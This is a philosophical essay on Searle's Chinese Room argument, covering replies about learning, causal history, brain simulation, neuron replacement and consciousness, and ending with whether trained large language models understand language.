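In a short 2004 commentary, "The Chinese Room Is a Trick", Peter Kugel argued that the room has no understanding because it is a defective simulation of a computer. A computer's program can change through experience, while the operator seems to have to follow the same book for ever. Kugel thought that repairing the simulation would remove the problem.

Kugel is right that the usual picture of the room makes computers look more rigid than they are. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that improved with play by adjusting the weight it gave to different features of a position. Later researchers in developmental robotics have tried to get robots to learn as children do, for instance by showing them an object from several angles while telling them its name.

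However, the room can easily include this kind of learning. The operator already has pencils and scratch paper, so he can have rules for erasing an entry on a page and writing another, which he would follow in the same way as the rest. A computer that learns does something similar, since it stores what it has learned as data and processes that data by rules. Whether a program counts as changing therefore depends mostly on how much we include in the program. If following a fixed rulebook can't give the operator understanding, also following rules for editing a few pages won't give it to him.

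### A camera that takes dumplings for hamburgers

To see what a rulebook that learns would add, suppose the robot works in a restaurant. When the camera points at a hamburger, the code 0417 appears on the operator's tape. His rulebook pairs 0417 with a Chinese character, and when he hands out that character, a loudspeaker says the Chinese word for hamburger. Then a technician rewires the camera so that 0417 appears when it points at a dumpling.

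The robot calls every dumpling a hamburger. A customer says in Chinese, "No, that's a dumpling." The operator looks up the characters, finds the response to a complaint, and hands out an apology. Because the rulebook is fixed, the robot calls the next dumpling a hamburger too.

In the other version, the page that pairs codes with characters is in pencil, and the operator has one more rule. Whenever the characters for "No, that's a" come in, he writes the character that follows them next to the code he has just used and puts a tick beside it. When that character has ten ticks, he erases the old one and writes the new one in its place. After customers have corrected him about dumplings ten times, 0417 is paired with the word for dumpling, and the customers are satisfied.

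Searle would say that nothing important has changed, because the operator has replaced one meaningless shape with another and doesn't know that there was a mistake, or any food. Kugel could say that the second robot has done what a learner does, since it formed a new connection in response to the outcome. Fodor in 1980 would not have accepted either version as a fair test, because both have a man in the middle, but he could have allowed that either robot might understand if it worked without the man.

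The example also raises a difficulty for externalists. If a symbol means whatever now causes it, then after the rewiring 0417 means dumpling. On this view, the robot with the fixed rulebook has identified the dumpling correctly and uses the wrong word for it. But we could also say that the robot mistakes dumplings for hamburgers. With a human waiter, we could tell which description was right, because a waiter who took the dumplings for hamburgers might bring ketchup. The robot has only one connection between the code and everything else, so we have no further evidence to decide between the two descriptions.

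Fodor later proposed a test for telling a symbol's meaning from mistaken uses of it. Suppose that before the rewiring, a badly lit dumpling sometimes produces 0417, but only because it looks like a hamburger on camera. If hamburgers stopped producing the code, badly lit dumplings would stop too, but hamburgers would go on producing it even if dumplings never did. The code therefore means hamburger, and producing it for a dumpling is a mistake. After the rewiring, dumplings produce the code whether or not hamburgers do, so by this test its meaning has changed. But it is odd that a technician could change what the robot means while everything the operator does stays the same.

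### Dretske on history, and Swampman

The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought that what an internal state means depends on how it came to do its job. He gave the example of a bird that eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, and gets sick. The bird has an internal state that occurs when it sees a butterfly with a monarch's markings. Because eating such a butterfly made it sick, this state now causes the bird to avoid them. Later the bird also avoids a viceroy, which looks like a monarch but is harmless. Dretske says the bird has misrepresented the viceroy. Learning gave the internal state the job of indicating monarchs, so the bird can be wrong when something else triggers it.

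On this account, learning adds connections and also makes what a state indicates part of the explanation of what the animal does. The bird avoids the butterfly because the same state indicated a poisonous butterfly in the past. By contrast, 0417 in the fixed rulebook leads to the word for hamburger because the programmers knew what the camera would do. The programmers chose the rule because of what the code indicates, and the robot only follows it. In the pencil version, the new entry is there because of what happened when the robot used the old one.

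This gives learning a more definite role than Kugel does, and it explains why we might regard a connection as the system's own. But the pencil version still seems very different from the bird's case, because the bird was sick and nothing bad happened to the robot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Tom Ziemke's 2016 proposal that a robot with layers of bodily regulation might have a basis for emotion and meaning. A robot that ran short of energy when it chose the wrong object would at least have something to lose by its mistakes. Searle would presumably reply that the operator could process the robot's battery readings without feeling hungry.

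Dretske's view has a strange consequence, which a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson illustrates. In 1987, Davidson imagined that lightning in a swamp destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree nearby into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman can't mean anything by the sounds he makes, because he has never learned what any of them refer to. Dretske accepted a similar conclusion, because nothing inside Swampman has acquired the function of indicating anything.

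Many people find this impossible to believe. Swampman can pick a hamburger from a menu and will complain if he gets dumplings. If he doesn't understand "hamburger" on his first evening, it is hard to say which later meal would make him understand it. Searle avoids this problem because he thinks an exact copy of his brain would produce the same mental states whatever its past.

Dretske compared Swampman to a car that forms by accident and is just like his own. A pointer in its dashboard doesn't move when the tank fills up. In Dretske's own car, this would mean that the fuel gauge was broken. But nobody designed the accidental car or gave its pointer the function of showing how much fuel is in the tank, so it isn't clear that the pointer is malfunctioning. This is a good reason to think that having a function depends on history. It is less clear that understanding does, since we can see what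 Swampman can do without asking where he came from.

### Acting on the world

The robot in Searle's answer has arms and legs, but the operator doesn't know that he is moving them. Described this way, the arms and legs add little to the camera. People who stress action have in mind a person's ability to decide what will affect her next. Someone who isn't sure whether an object is a dumpling can turn it over, cut it open or ask the cook.

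Some evidence suggests that this matters in development. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein reported an experiment with pairs of kittens whose only time in the light was in a round enclosure. One kitten walked around and pulled the other along in a small basket, so both saw much the same things. The kittens that had walked could use their sight to guide their movements normally. The ones that had only ridden did badly at tasks such as putting out their paws to meet an approaching surface, although they recovered after some days of freedom.

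The experiment tested how kittens learn to guide their movements by sight, not whether they understand language. Still, it suggests that a system that only receives signals can fail to learn something that an active system learns from the same signals. That would be a reason to build robots that explore, and it would count against a computer that only receives what people send it.

This difference would not show that understanding requires the ability to act at the time. Patients given muscle relaxants sometimes wake up during an operation, unable to move or speak, and can later report what the surgeons were saying. They understood the conversation as it happened, though they could not change their causal relation to anything mentioned in it.

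### Whether understanding requires the ability to change

The same kind of case also counts against the claim about learning. After an operation for epilepsy in 1953, Henry Molaison could form hardly any new lasting memories of facts or events. He still held conversations and did crosswords, and nobody doubted that he understood the words he had learned before the operation. He could still learn some physical skills, but we can imagine a drug that stops all learning for one minute. A person who heard "Your hamburger is ready" during that minute would surely still understand it.

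The Chinese room operator shows that being able to change one's causal relations to the world isn't enough for understanding. He is human, so his causal relations are as open to change as anyone's, and he could learn Chinese if he had a teacher. But he doesn't understand any Chinese now. If being able to change these relations were enough, he would already understand every language he could learn.

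| Case | Can still learn | Has learned the words from contact with the world | Understands the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator, for Chinese | Yes | No | No |
| Molaison, for English learned before 1953 | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Swampman, for English | Yes | No | Disputed |
| The robot with the pencil rulebook, for Chinese | Yes | To a small extent | Disputed |

In the two cases where people agree about understanding, it is associated with past contact, not with the present ability to learn. The phrase "can be changed" therefore emphasizes the wrong thing. The change that matters in Molaison's relations to the world happened many years earlier, when he was learning to talk. A defender of the reply would do better to say that humans understand because they have learned from causal contact with things, and to add that people normally keep learning.

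The Swampman case makes it doubtful that even this is strictly necessary. But Swampman came about by so unlikely a coincidence that we can ignore his case when asking how actual people and computers might come to understand anything.

### Connected and isolated systems

Having some causal connection to the world is too weak a requirement for understanding, since even the original Chinese room meets it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an early objection that the operator's symbols have meaning because they are Chinese writing. The room is causally connected to hamburgers because the people who wrote its rulebook had eaten them, which is partly why the character for hamburger appears where it does. Searle answered that the symbols' meaning is derived, because it depends on the minds of the people who write and read them. A defender of the causal reply should agree with him,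 because if a connection through the authors were enough, a cookbook would understand cooking.

The remaining claim is that understanding words for ordinary things normally requires having learned from contact with the world, or with people who can explain the words in terms of such contact. This is plausibly what the operator has for English and lacks for Chinese. The claim also applies to Schank's SAM, which had no sensors and had never been in a restaurant, so anyone who accepts it can agree with Searle that SAM was in the same situation as the operator.

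A history of causal contact with the world doesn't separate humans from computers. A human brain that has always been in a vat lacks that contact, and engineers can give a computer a camera, a pair of arms and a program that learns. The encyclopedia's account of Georges Rey's "modest mind" describes roughly this type of machine, which perceives, draws inferences, acts on its goals and translates Chinese into its own internal representations. Rey's machine could acquire a history of contact. It is harder to say whether a language model's training counts as the right kind of contact, because the model learns mostly from text that people wrote.

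Searle would deny that any of these machines understands, however long its history. He said in 1980 that his own understanding comes from his biological structure, which can produce perception, action and learning "under certain conditions". That structure separates him from every robot so far, but his claim is about what brains are made of and what they can cause. Anyone who wants to separate all humans from all computers needs an argument of that kind, because customers in a restaurant can correct the mistakes of both a waiter and a robot.

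## Whether the same reasoning would deny understanding to a brain

Searle attributed his own understanding to the biology of his brain. But a brain consists of cells that respond to chemicals and electrical charges, and no cell knows what a word means. Many critics think Searle's reasoning about computers would therefore also show that people understand nothing. Since people obviously do understand things, these critics conclude that the reasoning is faulty because it proves too much.

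### Kurzweil's substitution

Kurzweil made the objection by rewriting Searle's words. Searle had written that a computer succeeds by manipulating formal symbols, which have only the meaning we attach to them. Kurzweil replaced "computer" with "human brain", and the symbols with neurotransmitter concentrations and related mechanisms. Angelica (2001) quoted the passage in *RE*, a mailing list post. Neurotransmitters, the chemicals neurons use to signal to each other, don't mean anything either, so Kurzweil concluded that on Searle's reasoning the brain has no understanding. He put this more simply as "I understand English, but none of my neurons do" in a 1999 exchange of letters with Searle in The New York Review of Books.

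Kurzweil's substitution works against anyone who argues that a whole can't understand because its parts don't. In his reply to Kurzweil, Searle argued instead that the operator has no way to get from the syntax of the symbols to their semantics, and that if he can't do this from the syntax alone, the whole computer can't either. The substitution fits this argument less well because it drops the word "formal". A formal symbol, by definition, contributes nothing but its form, while a neurotransmitter has effects that depend on its chemistry. Searle accepted that meaningless things can produce understanding, since he thought the brain produces it out of them.

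Kurzweil could answer that the voltages in a computer have physical effects too. Searle would agree, but say that those effects belong to the machine and not to its program. So the objection doesn't refute his narrow conclusion that running a program is not enough for understanding. It is a stronger objection to the broad claim that a computer understands nothing. If meaningless chemicals can together produce understanding, we can't show that a computer lacks it just by pointing out that its parts are meaningless.

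### Cole's conscious neurons

Searle asks us to imagine being the operator. In 1984, Cole imagined instead that each of his own neurons was conscious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the neurons are aware of being doused with neurotransmitters, of firing, and of squirting neurotransmitters at their neighbours. Suppose that they think only in Chinese. They would find it hard to believe that their activity produces somebody who understands English and no Chinese. Cole would still understand English even though each neuron could truthfully report that it didn't understand a word of it.

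This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that nobody in the Chinese room could understand Chinese, but it doesn't show that anybody there does. Cole knows from his own case that he understands English, whether or not his neurons do. Assuming that the room contains someone in a similar position would beg the question.

Gottfried Leibniz described a similar difficulty in the early eighteenth century. He imagined enlarging a machine that could supposedly think and feel until we could walk into it, as we walk into a mill. We would see parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. If we walked through an enlarged brain, we would see at most squirts of neurotransmitters. Leibniz concluded that perception can't belong to a machine. Searle can't accept this, because he thinks the brain is a machine that understands. He therefore can't treat our failure to see understanding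 among a machine's parts as evidence that there is none.

### The brain simulator reply

Some people who heard Searle's argument at Berkeley and MIT suggested replacing the program's restaurant scripts with a simulation of every neuron firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker who is listening to a story and answering questions about it. If we deny that a machine running this simulation understands the story, they asked, wouldn't we also have to deny that the Chinese speaker does?

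Searle called this an odd reply for supporters of strong AI to make, since they were supposed to believe that we can understand the mind without knowing how the brain works. That is a fair complaint about the research programme, but someone might reasonably copy a brain because it is the only thing already known to produce understanding.

Searle's main answer was to imagine the man in the room operating a system of water pipes. Each connection between the pipes corresponds to a synapse, a junction between neurons, in the Chinese speaker's brain. When the question about the burnt hamburger arrives, the man looks up which valves to open and close. After he turns the right ones, the Chinese for "no" comes out at the far end. Searle asked where the understanding is in this system. The man doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle thought it was just as clear that the pipes don't.

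In the original room, the man handled all the symbols himself, so it was natural to ask whether he had learned anything from it. Here he only turns the valves, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we now rely on a feeling that waterworks don't understand things, much as Leibniz relied on our reaction to the mill. The feeling is strong, but few of us have any experience of waterworks as complicated as a brain. A human brain has roughly a hundred trillion synapses. With one valve for each, the man would need about three million years to turn every valve once at a rate of one a second.

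Searle argued that the man could memorise the pipes and do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination, and still not understand Chinese. But this again assumes that no part of a man can understand something that he doesn't.

The brain simulator reply also allows critics to accept Searle's conclusion about Schank's program while still holding that a computer could understand. The Churchlands agreed with Searle about the original room because they thought that brains don't apply rules to symbols. In their view, a brain is a connectionist network, in which many simple units affect one another through connections of different strengths. In *Microcognition*, Andy Clark similarly accepted that a computer running Schank's program knows nothing about restaurants. He thought that understanding depends on a much finer level of organisation, such as that of a neural network, and he called this view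 "microfunctionalism".

All of this assumes that a computer could simulate a brain in enough detail, which Copeland thinks nobody has established. People often cite the Church-Turing thesis in support, but it concerns procedures that a clerk could carry out by rote, and the brain might have basic operations that a clerk couldn't carry out that way. Mark Sprevak argued in 2007 that if it does, Searle's room can't be used against the view that the mind is whatever the brain computes, because the man in the room could not carry out the brain's procedure.

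### Crowds that work like a brain

Several thought experiments use people instead of the pipes. In a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and spend four hours doing small calculations on binary numbers and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Lawrence Davis, in a talk at MIT in 1974, described a giant robot whose inner workings are telephone lines and offices full of staff. If a mental state such as pain is defined by what it does in a system, the robot could be in pain while the staff worked calmly.

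Ned Block published the best-known version in 1978. Every citizen of China gets a list of telephone numbers. Certain citizens start by calling everyone on their lists, and anyone whose phone rings then calls everyone on theirs. Nobody needs to speak, because only the pattern of calls matters, and the lists reproduce the pattern in which neurons set one another off when someone is in pain. Block asked whether it was plausible that the population as a whole would be in pain while none of its members felt any.

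Most people find it very implausible. But Block was mainly concerned with *qualia*, the felt qualities of experiences, and he was one of the first to defend the systems reply. One can doubt that a nation could have a headache and still think that the nation as a whole could understand a Chinese sentence. Kurzweil went further. He imagined a hundred trillion people simulating a Chinese speaker's brain, and said that this system would certainly know Chinese and that we would be in no position to deny that it was conscious.

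In 1990 Searle argued against the Churchlands by imagining a gym full of people who speak only English and do the work of the units in a connectionist network. They would produce good Chinese answers without learning any Chinese. Copeland made the familiar point about parts and wholes, but also replied that Searle had misused the idea of simulation. Searle is right that a simulation can lack the properties of the thing it simulates, so we can't infer that a real network of neurons fails to understand Chinese just because a simulation of it fails to. By that reasoning, a real fire would be harmless because a computer simulation of it doesn't burn anything down. Searle could still use the gym against a computer that only simulates a network, but not against the network itself.

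### Causal powers

Searle answers the charge that he has proved too much by saying that brains understand, but not by running a program. He accepts that the brain runs programs, since in his view almost anything does under some description. But he assumes, as an empirical fact, that certain processes in the brain are enough to produce intentionality. A program specifies only a series of formal steps, and when a machine runs it, its only causal power is to bring about the next step. Any other causal power the machine has comes from what it is made of.

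Searle compared understanding with lactation and photosynthesis. Nobody expects a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk, and he argued that a perfect record of which neurons fire and when would likewise be only the "formal shadow" of what the brain does. He also accused supporters of strong AI of a kind of dualism, because they deny that the mind is supernatural but treat it as having no essential connection with the brain.

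Searle later called his position *biological naturalism*, which holds that lower-level processes in the brain cause conscious states, and that these states are higher-level features of the brain. SIUE's lecture notes *Searle* explain that on this view single neurons have no mentality. He thus agreed with Kurzweil about neurons but disagreed about why the whole brain is different.

Biological naturalism allows that things without brains like ours could have minds. Searle said in 1980 that Martians might have intentionality even though their brains were made of different stuff, and that this was an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. He didn't object to the claim that engineers would one day build devices with the right causal powers, but said this was no longer the thesis he had set out to refute. In a 1999 exchange in The New York Review of Books,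 Kurzweil complained that Searle would allow consciousness only to things that squirt neurotransmitters. Searle replied that he had "no objection in principle" to an artificial brain with a different chemistry, provided that it could cause consciousness as our brains do.

This answer is consistent, and it explains why Searle can deny understanding to the program without denying it to people. But it leaves what brains have mostly unexplained. He described the answer as a trivial consequence of his view that anything capable of producing intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's. "Causal powers" refers to whatever the brain does that produces understanding, without specifying what that is. Searle (1998) wrote that explaining exactly how the brain causes consciousness would be the most important scientific discovery of our era, and he allowed that neurons and synapses might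 not be the right units to study.

That makes it hard to see how Searle could know that other things lack these powers. In 1980 he wrote that intentionality needs the right material, and he ruled out water pipes, wind, stones and toilet paper. He is probably right about toilet paper, but this doesn't follow from anything he says about programs. Unless we know what the right material does, we can't easily say what a computer chip would have to do to match it.

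Kurzweil thought that a well-designed artificial stomach could digest a pizza, although a computer simulation of a stomach can't. He proposed to build an artificial brain in the same way, which he called a "functionally equivalent re-creation". Searle objected that the phrase is ambiguous. His pocket calculator is functionally equivalent to him, or better, at producing answers to sums, but it doesn't have the conscious thoughts he has when he works them out.

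We can easily tell whether an artificial stomach works because we know that a stomach is supposed to digest food. An artificial brain that produces the right behaviour works if that is all a brain is supposed to do, but if a brain is also supposed to produce conscious thoughts, we need another way to check.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn tried to make the appeal to causal powers look absurd in a 1980 comment on Searle's paper. He imagined replacing more and more of your brain cells with computer chips, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaces. You would go on speaking exactly as before, but if Searle was right, Pylyshyn wrote, you would "eventually stop meaning anything by it", and your words would become just noises that the circuits caused you to make.

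Searle didn't have to accept this, because chips that replace neurons might have the right causal powers. In his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he considered several possible outcomes of such an operation. In one, your mental life would carry on as before. In another, your conscious experience would shrink while your behaviour stayed the same. You might realise that you were going blind and want to say so, but hear your own voice report that you could see a red object.

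Chalmers argued in 1996 that the second outcome is implausible because of what would happen in the middle stages. Gradual change alone doesn't prove this, since a man who loses one hair at a time still goes bald. If you noticed your experience fading, you would have the horrified new thought about going blind. But if every chip does just what the old neuron did, nothing in the brain's organisation has changed that could account for that thought. If you didn't notice, then halfway through you would sincerely describe bright colours and sharp pains and be wrong about nearly all of them, although there was nothing wrong with your reasoning. Chalmers also imagined a switch that connects you alternately to a piece of your brain and to its silicon copy. If the two produced different experiences, yours would change with each flip, and you would never remark on it.

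Searle could accept these consequences, but they would be a serious drawback of his view. In 1984, Cole and Foelber extended this kind of story by imagining the neurons replaced one by one with something immaterial. If the mind survived that too, it would not depend on any particular material.

A version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes the Chinese room operator, Searle. A man, Otto, has a disease that destroys one of his neurons. Surgeons place a tiny artificial neuron, a "synron", beside it and connect it to the same synapses. When other neurons stimulate the synron, a light goes on in the Chinese room. Searle consults his program and moves valves and switches, which send a radio signal that makes the synron release neurotransmitters as the old neuron would have. Neither Searle nor Otto knows about the arrangement. As the disease gets worse, Searle takes over more of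 Otto's neurons, until he controls them all.

Since the signals are the same, Otto goes on talking about his family and his lunch. It is hard to believe that he stopped understanding English when Searle took over the first neuron, and no later neuron seems a more likely point. But if he still understands English at the end, then somebody can understand a language because an operator who knows nothing about him is following rules. This case supports the systems reply and the virtual mind reply better than the original room does, because it starts with a person who undoubtedly understands.

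Searle could still reply that the causal powers are in the brain's remaining chemistry, since the synrons release real neurotransmitters even when all the neurons have gone. To rule this out, the surgeons would have to replace the chemicals as well, which would make the case the same as that of Pylyshyn's chips.

These operations are far beyond present surgery. Kurzweil mentioned existing devices that help people with deafness and Parkinson's disease. But these devices assist the nervous system at only a few points, and nobody needs to think they do any of the understanding.

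### The other minds reply

Another objection, which Searle heard at Yale, is that we know other people understand Chinese only by their behaviour, so if a computer behaves as well as they do, we should say that it understands too. Searle replied that the issue was what we attribute to people when we say that they understand, not how we know that they do. He argued that we can't be attributing just symbol handling with the right output, because that can occur without understanding. He added that it is no use to "feign anesthesia", meaning to pretend that we have no mental states of our own.

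This is right but incomplete, since we still need to decide who understands and who doesn't. If visitors from another planet learned Chinese, we would surely take them to understand it long before we knew what was in their heads. In *Letter from Hans Moravec*, Moravec (1999) said that Searle's argument showed a gap between the intuitions of traditional philosophy and the new sciences of the mind. He thought it makes sense to attribute thoughts to machines for the same reasons we attribute them to people.

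Searle discussed these reasons in answering the *combination reply*, which puts a complete brain simulation into the head of a robot that behaves just like a person. He agreed that we couldn't resist saying that such a robot had intentionality if we knew nothing more about it. We attribute mental states to dogs and monkeys because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and because they are made of similar stuff to us. But if we found out that the robot's behaviour came entirely from a formal program, we would no longer need to suppose that it had a mind.

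A stronger form of the objection that Searle proves too much applies his reasoning to the brain. Suppose neuroscientists could explain every movement of your mouth by the chemistry of your neurons, without mentioning what you meant. By the standard Searle applies to the robot, they would no longer need to suppose that you had a mind. He can reply that you know from your own case that you understand, and that other people have brains like yours. This is a good reason to believe in other human minds, but it isn't much of a reason to deny that the robot has one, since Searle allows that Martians could have minds without brains like ours. Steven Pinker mentions a science fiction story in which aliens refuse to believe that humans think after discovering that our heads are full of meat.

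The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further problem about evolution. Natural selection depends on what animals do. If a creature that merely processes information would behave exactly like one that understands, then understanding gives no advantage, so it is puzzling that understanding evolved. However, Searle can say that selection favours whatever mechanism is available. Nobody finds it puzzling that hearts evolved, even though a mechanical pump could keep an animal alive just as well.

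### Whether understanding requires consciousness

Searle's answers about brains are largely about consciousness. He connected it with understanding by holding that genuine mental states must be at least potentially conscious. Because potential consciousness is enough, he can say that a sleeping person still understands English. Terry Horgan agreed in 2013 that the Chinese room shows that genuine intentionality requires states with a felt character. Harnad holds a related view, that a well-connected robot might still lack the feeling of understanding. Chalmers opposes Searle in this debate but also thinks that the real issue was always consciousness.

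Dennett thinks Searle confuses the claim that we can't get meaning from syntax with the claim that we can't get *awareness* of meaning from syntax. He thinks Searle's examples support at most the second. On Dretske's account, for example, a bird that has learned to avoid monarch butterflies has a state that means "monarch", though the bird presumably doesn't know this. Dennett goes further than Dretske and says that even our own states have meaning only in the sense that attributing meaning to them helps others predict what we will do.

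The operator's case can't show whether Dennett is right, because the operator is neither aware of what the Chinese word for hamburger means nor able to use it to get one. We would need a case in which someone has the awareness without the ability, or the ability without the awareness. Suppose you ask a woman for the sum of 5 and 7, and she says "12", but in her conscious experience she heard you ask about 10 and 14. If everything else she says and does fits 5 and 7, the experience seems to have had no part in her understanding of the question. But the case is so strange that it is hard to be sure, and someone who agrees with Horgan could say that she got the right answer without understanding the question.

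The comparison between a brain and the room depends heavily on whether understanding requires consciousness. If it does, Block's nation and the water pipes are directly relevant, and many people who would credit them with knowing Chinese will hesitate to credit them with feeling anything. If it doesn't, their lack of feeling doesn't show that they lack understanding, and a supporter of the systems reply needs to show only that they represent and use information as a Chinese speaker does.

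Consciousness can't be the whole difference, though, since the operator is conscious. He also has a human brain with the usual neurotransmitters, and he understands no Chinese. If he studied Chinese for a few years, the main change in his brain would be in how strongly neurons affect one another, and its basic chemistry would stay much the same. This supports Boden, who thought that psychologists should care about the functions that biochemistry makes possible and not about the biochemistry as such. But Searle could still say that these connections produce understanding only between living cells.

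It is similarly uncertain what consciousness depends on. Some research on anaesthesia suggests that people lose consciousness when the drugs disrupt connections and the flow of information in the cortex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if consciousness depends on the flow of information, this would favour Searle's opponents, and that if it depends on something lower-level and more biological, this would favour Searle. But in an anaesthetised patient, the information flows through neurons, so the research can't easily show whether consciousness depends on the flow or on the biology of the neurons. An artificial brain could separate the two, but its reports wouldn't settle the question, because it would say that it was conscious whether it was or not.

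## Whether a trained language model is in the operator's position

Schank's group wrote down what usually happens in restaurants, and Searle imagined programmers who wrote rules for answering questions in Chinese. Nobody writes such rules for a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT. Its ability to produce Chinese comes from billions of numbers, called *weights*, which a training procedure has adjusted to fit a huge amount of text.

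Searle also asked readers to suppose that nobody could tell the operator's answers from a native speaker's. No computer could give such answers in 1980, but van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) report in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that current language models can pass the Turing test. The question of whether such a computer is in the operator's position now applies to actual machines.

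### How weights replace the rulebook

A language model first breaks text into tokens. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann's *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a program splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model turns each number into a *vector*, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds, using its weights, and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The vector for "bat" might start with features of both animals and sport, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The computer picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

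The training procedure gives the model a piece of text such as "the cat sat on the", compares its prediction with the actual next word, "mat", and changes the weights slightly to make "mat" more likely. It repeats this many times with different text. Developers then usually *fine-tune* the model. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the procedure makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely.

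A model can't do all this by storing how often every sequence of words occurs. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, notes that a table for sequences of ten words, with a vocabulary of 100,000, could need 10<sup>50</sup> numbers. A trained model has far fewer, so it has to learn regularities that also apply to sentences that weren't in its training data.

If the Chinese room ran a language model, the rulebook would be short. It would contain instructions for multiplying, adding and finding the right weights, and the same instructions would work for Chinese and English. The weights would fill miles of shelves, and no single page of them would be about a particular topic, such as restaurants.

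Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, points out that somebody had to understand Chinese to write Searle's rulebook. But engineers who can't read Chinese could train a model on Chinese text. The people who wrote the text understood it, so their understanding would still shape the weights, although none of them stated the rules.

### Doing the arithmetic by hand

The operator could still run the program by hand if he lived long enough, though each token would take him thousands of years. He would convert the Chinese characters to numbers, do the arithmetic, roll dice to choose among the likely tokens, and convert the result back to characters. He would learn no more Chinese from this than from Searle's rulebook.

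The operator could even do the training by hand. Using Chinese books, he would calculate a prediction for each next character, compare it with the printed one, and correct the weights. He would eventually produce his own rulebook for Chinese without knowing the language.

Searle's narrow conclusion applies to language models just as it does to SAM. If running a program isn't enough to make the operator understand, it doesn't matter whether people wrote the program's contents or a training procedure produced them. The systems reply and the virtual mind reply don't need to change either, because the operator's ignorance still doesn't show whether something else understands. Training also doesn't affect the argument about whether a processor follows rules, since language models run on processors that work in much the same way as older ones.

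The difference matters more to critics who agreed with Searle about Schank's program because of the kind of program it was. Clark and the Churchlands thought that understanding depends on something like a neural network. A language model is a network in this broad sense, though an ordinary computer simulates it, so they could agree with Searle about SAM and disagree with him about ChatGPT. Rapaport looked for meaning in the connections among symbols, and a language model has far more of these than SAM did. Training also gives a model's internal states the kind of history that Dretske thought meaning requires, because they have their current roles as a result of having led to better predictions in the past. Programmers gave SAM's restaurant script its role using their own knowledge of restaurants.

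### The octopus on the cable

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone, however much text it gets. In their thought experiment, as van Duijn and colleagues recount it, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus listens in, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually begins to impersonate one of the islanders. It succeeds at small talk, but when the other islander asks for help fighting off a bear, it fails because it has never had access to the world that the words refer to.

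The octopus resembles a trained model more than the operator does, because it works out the patterns for itself. But Searle supposed that the operator's answers would be perfect, whereas the octopus fails when asked for advice about a bear. Current chatbots offer sensible advice about bears because their training text contains plenty of it, while the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from. Bender and Koller's main claim could still be true, since one could learn which Chinese sentences usually follow a sentence about a bear without learning that any of them is about an animal.

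Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody perceives justice or a prime number, but people can learn from text how these relate to other things. This view is close to Rapaport's and, like his, works better for abstract concepts such as numbers than for things we can perceive, such as hamburgers.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a language model's words may refer to things because the model learned from the writing of people whose words do. We can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because we belong to a community that has kept using his name. This is plausible, but someone can use a word that refers to something without understanding the word. When the operator copies out the Chinese word for hamburger, the word refers to hamburgers, but he doesn't know that.

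Ellie Pavlick thinks we should settle the question by studying models' internal representations instead of using thought experiments. Some results suggest that text contains more of the world's structure than one might expect. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that models trained only on text arrange colour words in a pattern similar to that of human colour perception. Roma Patel and Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 a few examples of words such as "left" and "north" in a grid made of text. GPT-3 could then apply direction words missing from the examples, even when the researchers rotated the grid, but it failed when they scrambled which word went with which direction. The model had apparently learned how directions relate to one another and needed only a few examples to apply this to a particular grid.

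In a 2022 survey taken before ChatGPT was released, about half of language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Whether training connects a model to the world

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how a model's vectors could be about anything outside the text. People use "grounding" for a word's connection to other words, to stored facts, to sensory representations, or to what speakers have in common. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the problem concerns only *referential grounding*, the connection between words and the things they refer to.

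They hold that an internal state has this connection if it carries information about something through a causal relation and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information. Suppose people see hamburgers and write about them, and a model trained on their writing forms a state that occurs when a passage is about hamburgers. If training preserved the state because it improved the model's predictions, its history is rather like that of the state that makes Dretske's bird avoid monarchs. The state can also be wrong, as when it occurs for a passage about dumplings.

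One difficulty is that this training rewards a model for matching text, not for being right about food. If most writers believed that hamburgers contained ham, a model would predict their sentences better by making the same mistake. We could therefore say that the state's function is to carry information about how people write. Fine-tuning helps here because a human rater can mark down an answer for being false, and Coelho Mollo and Millière make their claim particularly for models fine-tuned on human feedback. Schüle doubts that this matters so much, because he thinks such fine-tuning mainly controls a model's output and leaves its internal representations, and so its grasp of meaning, largely unchanged.

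*Meaning and understanding in large language models*, a 2023 paper, points out that Coelho Mollo and Millière don't take a position on whether models understand language, and asks what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Grounding would at least give the symbols a meaning that doesn't depend on whoever reads them, which Searle denied they had. But if the operator ran the model by hand, the numbers on his scratch paper would come from the same training, so on this theory they would be about hamburgers even though he wouldn't know it.

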